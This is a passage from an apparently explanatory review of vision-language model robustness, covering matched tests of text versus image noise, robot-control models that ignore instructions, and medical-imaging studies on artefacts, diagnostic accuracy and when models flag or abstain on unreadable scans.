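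The usual settings don't put word noise and image noise on a common scale. Errors in 10% of words, for example, have no natural equivalent on a scale of image severity. *Robustness Analysis of Video-Language Models Against Visual and Language Perturbations* (2022) divides each noisy score by the clean score, which corrects for differences in the models' clean performance but not for the strength of the noise.

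Human checks help more, but only if they measure the right thing. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift* (2022), ten judges confirmed that 99% of the altered image-text pairs still belonged together, so the changes rarely destroyed the overall meaning. Because almost every pair passed, this result can't show that the image and text changes were equally strong. The participants in Zhao and colleagues' study judged whether typing errors looked natural, not whether the original words could be recovered.

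Latif and colleagues come closer to comparing the two kinds of noise. People in their study answered about 80% of questions correctly when both the image and the question were corrupted. The researchers count this as a loss of about 20 points, which assumes that people would have answered every clean question correctly. They also give no separate results for corrupted images and corrupted questions, so the two effects can't be compared.

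### A matched test

A fair comparison would equalize what a reader can still recover. Pictures of text are the easiest place to start, because the same problem exists in both formats:

1. Take a set of problems, each as typed text and as a picture of that text.
2. Add typing errors to the typed versions at several rates, and noise to the pictures at several strengths.
3. Ask people to write out the original problem from each noisy version. Nobody should see the same problem twice.
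4. Choose an error rate and a noise strength at which people restore the same share $R$ of the problems, including every number.
5. Test the model on the clean and noisy versions of both formats.

The quantity of interest is the difference between the two losses:

$$D=\left(A_{\text{picture}}^{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{picture}}^{\text{noisy}}\right)-\left(A_{\text{typed}}^{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{typed}}^{\text{noisy}}\right).$$

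Subtracting each format's clean score removes the text-image accuracy gap from the result. If $D$ is positive, the model loses more accuracy from noise in the image than from equally recoverable typing errors.

Suppose people restore 95% of the problems in both formats. A model that restores as many should lose about 5% of its correct answers. The following scores are invented.

| | Clean | Noisy | Loss | Loss expected at $R=95\%$ |
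|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 80% | 72% | 8 points | 4.0 points |
| Picture | 74% | 70% | 4 points | 3.7 points |

Here $D$ is −4 points. The model reads the text in the noisy pictures about as well as people do, but half its loss on typed problems comes from typing errors that people could have corrected. If the typing errors had been milder, the model could have appeared equally robust in both formats.

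The measured loss depends on who or what reads the text. A text-recognition program may read noisy print very well but copy "expkains" unchanged, so every typing error would count as a permanent loss. People use the context to restore the word. The dictionary-based corrector that Zhu and colleagues built falls in between, restoring the original word 67–70% of the time. A program can replace human readers only if it can use context in both formats.

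Photographs need a different measure, because there is no original text to write out. Researchers could choose a level of image noise and a level of question noise that each lower people's accuracy by the same amount, such as five points. The match would hold only for the questions tested, since blur that hides a road sign may leave the car beside it easy to recognize. Repeating the comparison at several levels would show whether a model's accuracy falls gradually or drops sharply at a certain level.

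### When a model ignores one of its inputs

Even a matched test can mislead if a model barely uses one input. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten robot-control models in simulation. These models take camera images and a written instruction, such as to pick up a can of soup, and output a robot arm's movements. The researchers varied seven things, including the camera position, image noise and blur, and the wording of the instruction.

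Rewording the instruction lowered the success rate by 25.3 points on average, the second-smallest drop of the seven. Image noise and blur lowered it by about 40 points, and a changed camera position by about 62. But the two versions of the π0 model lost more from reworded instructions (33.2 and 22.2 points) than from image noise (14.8 and 9.7).

To find out why rewording did comparatively little harm, Fei and colleagues removed the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT, one of the more successful models, performed about as well as before on a group of tasks with various objects, and its success rate dropped sharply only on long tasks with several steps. They then kept the scene the same but changed the goal, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot often went for the original object. OpenVLA-OFT had apparently learned to match movements to scenes, so it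 could tolerate a reworded instruction without relying on the instruction's meaning.

Not all ten models ignored language completely, since the original OpenVLA lost 49.7 points after rewording. But the results show that a small loss can mean either that a model recovered the meaning despite the change or that it never needed the words.

*Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2023) found that older vision-language models lost more from text corruptions than from image corruptions on all three tasks tested. When the researchers replaced the images with blanks, the models still answered several questions correctly. The researchers suggest that the text mattered more to the answers than the images did, which would also explain why corrupting it did more harm.

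A matched test therefore needs to remove each input in turn, as well as degrade it. The no-image baseline removes the image, and the blank instruction removes the text. A stricter check is to change an input so that the correct answer changes, as with the tomato sauce. This is stricter because a model that fails without an instruction may only be reacting to an unfamiliar input, while one that follows the new instruction must be using the words.

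## Medical scans with artefacts

A radiographer who gets an unreadable scan usually repeats it. Most tests of VLMs give no credit for the equivalent response, saying that the image is too poor to judge. Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, tested both whether models give this response and how well they detect disease.

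The study used three kinds of image: brain MRI scans with and without tumours, chest X-rays with and without pneumonia or COVID-19, and optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina in cross-section, with and without macular disease. Each set had 100 healthy and 100 diseased images.

Artefacts are distortions caused by the patient's movement, the equipment or the operator. Cheng and colleagues used software to add noise, motion, cropping, rotation or a bias field, which is a smooth variation in brightness, to scans. Weak artefacts partly obscure an image but leave it interpretable, while strong ones are meant to make a diagnosis impossible.

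The models were GPT-4o, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June and October 2024), Llama 3.2 11B and two medical models, MedGemma and BiomedCLIP. BiomedCLIP only scores fixed labels, so it cannot comment on image quality. A structured prompt allowed only a label such as "diseased" or "normal", a standard prompt did not restrict the form of the answer, and a third prompt required step-by-step reasoning.

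Cheng and colleagues sorted the answers by hand into four groups: normal, diseased, poor image quality, and refusals or advice to see a specialist. They counted the last two groups as errors when calculating accuracy. Images with strong artefacts have no correct diagnosis, so for those the study reports only how often models flagged poor quality.

| Average over models | Brain MRI | OCT | Chest X-ray |
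|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original images | 64.5% | 60.2% | 60.4% |
| Relative change with weak artefacts | −3.3% | −9.1% | −10.5% |
| Strong artefacts flagged | 19.4% | 12.8% | 11.5% |

The losses from weak artefacts look small partly because the models were only slightly more accurate than guessing to begin with, and guessing would score 50%. Their average accuracy on X-rays was only about 10 points above chance, and a relative loss of 10.5% from that average is about 6 points.

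The best model depended on the type of scan. BiomedCLIP was the most accurate on original MRI scans (77.0%) and X-rays (76.0%), and GPT-4o on OCT (77.8%). Llama classified most images as diseased and MedGemma classified most as normal, so both scored poorly.

Noise generally did more harm than the other artefacts, especially on X-rays, where it lowered BiomedCLIP's accuracy to 46.6%, no better than guessing. Some artefacts raised scores. Weak cropping raised the newer Claude's accuracy on MRI scans by a relative 13.3%, to 73.9%, perhaps because it removed blank background. A weak bias field raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 8.9%, possibly because the model refused fewer questions.

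### Missed tumours and false alarms

A model's accuracy can rise even as it misses more diseased scans. The clearest example is BiomedCLIP on MRI scans with weak noise. Sensitivity is the share of diseased scans that a model classifies as diseased, and specificity is the share of healthy scans that it classifies as healthy. Half the scans are diseased, so accuracy is the average of the two, and specificity can be calculated from the published accuracy and sensitivity.

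| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Tumours missed per 100 | False alarms per 100 healthy scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.0% | 95.0% | 59.0% | 5 | 41 |
| Weak noise | 80.1% | 78.2% | 82.0% | 22 | 18 |

The 3-point rise in accuracy amounts to about six scans and could be chance, but the fall in sensitivity is too large to be. With noise, BiomedCLIP missed more than four times as many tumours as it did without noise.

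Whether this makes the model worse depends on how common tumours are and how much each error costs. If a share $\pi$ of patients have a tumour, a miss costs $m$ and a false alarm costs $f$, the average cost per scan is

$$\pi\,m\,(1-\text{sensitivity})+(1-\pi)\,f\,(1-\text{specificity}).$$

In the test, where $\pi$ is 0.5, noise does more harm than good if a miss is more than 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 5% of patients had tumours, a miss would have to be more than 26 times as bad for this to hold. Among 1,000 patients at that 5% rate, noise would raise missed tumours from about 3 to 11 and lower false alarms from about 390 to 171.

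Much of this change may come from a shift in BiomedCLIP's scores towards "normal" rather than from lost information. If the scores of healthy and diseased scans follow bell curves of equal width, the published rates imply that the distance between the curves' centres fell only from 1.87 to 1.69 standard deviations. Moving the cut-off to restore the original false-alarm rate would then bring sensitivity back to about 93%. BiomedCLIP is a CLIP-type model, so this could be the same kind of shared shift that biases CLIP's labels on corrupted photographs.

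Accuracy also counts a refusal the same as a wrong diagnosis, even though a refused scan goes back to a doctor, while a false "normal" may lead to the patient being sent home. GPT-4o's sensitivity on X-rays with motion artefacts fell from 80.9% with the structured prompt to 33.1% with step-by-step reasoning. Cheng and colleagues attribute such declines to more frequent refusals.

A similar calculation shows when a model should flag a scan. Suppose the penalty is 100 for a miss, 5 for a false alarm and 2 for a repeat scan, and the image is so degraded that even an ideal reasoner could rely only on the 5% base rate of disease. The average penalty is then 5 for answering "normal", 4.75 for answering "diseased" and 2 for repeating the scan. Yet a model that always answered "normal" would be 95% accurate while missing every case of disease.

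### Flagging unreadable scans

The low average flag rates hide large differences between models and artefacts.

| Model | Image and strong artefact | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | MRI, noise | 94.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | MRI, motion | 82.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | MRI, motion | 62.9% |
| GPT-4o | MRI, motion | 23.0% |
| MedGemma | OCT, bias field | 69.0% |
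| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | OCT, bias field | 47.1% |

The June version of Claude never flagged strong rotation. This failure is less serious than it seems, because rotation changes only an image's orientation, and a doctor could turn the image back. Including rotation therefore probably makes the average flag rates look worse than they should.

The prompt made a large difference. With strong noise on MRI scans, the newer Claude flagged 62.9% of images under the standard prompt but 5.1% under the structured one, which left almost no room for a comment on quality. (The study gives exactly the same 62.9%, with the same confidence interval, for motion, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.)

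Asking a model to reason step by step did not always produce a trustworthy explanation. On original X-rays, MedGemma's reasoning contradicted its own conclusion in 20.4% of cases, and weak motion artefacts raised this to 42.7%.

Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on naturally flawed photographs of the back of the eye. MedGemma flagged 78% of 100 photographs that eye doctors had classed as ungradable, the highest rate of any model. With milder defects, its specificity fell by 77.5% in relative terms, so it misclassified many healthy eyes as diseased. Even on good photographs, GPT-4o's accuracy of 73.1% and specificity of 96.0% imply that it detected only about half the cases of diabetic eye disease.

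None of the study's three measures counts how often a model flags a good scan by mistake. This makes the high flag rates hard to judge, since a model that called every scan unreadable would score 100%. Likewise, a prompt that increases flags on bad scans is an improvement only if it doesn't increase them as much on good ones.

### Newer models

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are now several generations old, but later studies still find that artefacts lower accuracy, though by very different amounts. *MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, at two severity levels set by radiologists. Average accuracy fell by 3.0 points to 36.6%, with most of the drop at the higher severity, while the models' confidence stayed high. Radiologists had removed images that no longer showed the features needed for an answer, so the test does not reward refusal.

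Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 2.5 points in one of Liu and colleagues' averages but 36.1 points in a test from *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The two studies degraded the images differently. Cui and colleagues also measured only accuracy on these questions, so a reply that an image was too poor to read would have counted as an error.

Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, measured how often models abstained on both good and inadequate scans. They gave four models MRI scans from 90 patients and asked which of two types of brain tumour each patient had. The prompt told the models to answer "UNSURE" if the findings were insufficient. They then removed every slice that showed the tumour or the swelling around it. The table gives the share of "UNSURE" answers for two types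 of MRI, one that uses a contrast agent and one, called T2, that doesn't.

| Model | Contrast, complete | Contrast, tumour removed | T2, complete | T2, tumour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.3% | 73.3% | 8.9% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 41.1% | 10.0% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 3.3% | 68.9% | 28.9% | 98.9% |
| MedGemma-27B | 2.3% | 23.9% | 34.4% | 72.2% |

All four models abstained much more often when the evidence was missing. But MedGemma still named a tumour type in 76% of the contrast scans that no longer showed a tumour, and Gemini did so in 59%.

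When most scans are adequate, even a low rate of mistaken flags can produce more wrong flags than correct ones. If 50 of 1,000 scans were inadequate and GPT-5.4 flagged scans at its T2 rates, it would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag about 85. But some abstentions on complete scans may be sensible, because GPT-5.4 identified the tumour type in only 52.2% of the T2 scans.

The remaining slices were clear, so these results don't show that newer models recognize unreadable scans. It may be easier for a model to detect that a clear image shows no tumour than to detect that noise could be hiding one.

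### Abstention under noise

Hao and Floresca (2026) ran a closer follow-up in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*. They gave models an explicit option to abstain and made images steadily noisier or blurrier until they were completely black. Only MedGemma answered enough questions correctly and confidently on clean images for a full analysis. In each of three sets, it abstained on at most 2.9% of clean images.

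Hao and Floresca started with cases that MedGemma had answered correctly and confidently. They looked for the lowest artefact severity at which the share of correct, confident answers fell to what a model could score by always giving the same answer. The table shows the share of all cases in which MedGemma still gave a diagnosis or a yes/no answer at that severity, and the share of all cases in which that answer was wrong.

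| Images | Damage | Still answered | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | noise | 100% | 63.6% |
| Skin lesions | blur | 100% | 65.0% |
| Eye photographs | noise | 64.8% | 37.9% |
| Eye photographs | blur | 16.0% | 8.6% |
| Radiology, yes/no questions | noise | 84.4% | 17.2% |
| Radiology, yes/no questions | blur | 86.7% | 19.5% |

Hao and Floresca call it a "mirage" when a model keeps answering at this point, but answering isn't always a mistake. On the radiology questions, nearly four in five of MedGemma's answers were still correct. Its skin-lesion results were much worse, because it was usually wrong and never abstained.

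The seemingly appropriate caution on the eye photographs, especially under blur, may partly reflect the order of the answer options. When the image was completely black, MedGemma abstained in all 256 cases with the abstention option at the end of the list, but never when Hao and Floresca moved that option to the beginning or the middle. The original abstentions therefore depended on the order of the options and are poor evidence that the model had recognized an unreadable image.

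Some models abstain far too often. Ovis, a general-purpose VLM in the same study, abstained on all 2,930 clean eye photographs. It would have a perfect flag rate on damaged photographs, but it would be useless in a clinic because it abstains on clean ones too.

Models also differ in how often they abstain when the scan is missing altogether. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) offered "none of the above" as an answer when the mammogram was blank, missing or replaced by an unrelated photograph. On questions about how suspicious the mammogram looked, InternVL and Qwen models chose that answer 75–100% of the time. Lingshu, a medical model, chose it only for the unrelated photograph, and MedGemma hardly ever chose it.

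Changing the prompt can help, as it did for Claude. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) hid the main lesion in 200 skin images. When asked for a direct diagnosis, MedGemma-4B abstained in 12% of cases and otherwise tended to diagnose a common skin cancer. When told to describe the image before deciding, it abstained in 72%. Describing the image may help the model detect that the lesion isn't visible, but it could also make the model abstain more often on readable images.

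### Checking quality before diagnosis

Cheng and colleagues suggest adding a separate quality check before diagnosis, but a VLM may not be reliable for that check. In *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias*, Ouaari, Vorwalder and Pfeifer (2026) asked 16 open models to rate the quality of medical images from 1 to 5. Pixelation lowered the average rating by 20.6%, but some models rated corrupted mammograms up to 31% higher than clean ones.

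Text unrelated to the pixels also changed the ratings. Attributing a clean image to a world-class institution in the prompt raised its rating by 17.2% on average, while attributing it to an old device lowered the rating by 14.7%. A quality check is supposed to assess the image itself, although a hospital's equipment can be a reasonable clue when the image is hard to judge.

VLMs are also unreliable at simpler checks. *MedObvious* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 VLMs could verify that an image showed the right body part, in a plausible orientation and without obvious faults. Several models reported faults in normal images, and accuracy differed substantially between multiple-choice and open questions.

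A clinic also has to decide what to do when an image is flagged as ungradable. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, a review of systems that screen for an eye disease, points out that leaving ungradable images out of the results can make a system look more accurate than it is. Referring every patient with an ungradable image to a specialist raises sensitivity but may lower specificity.
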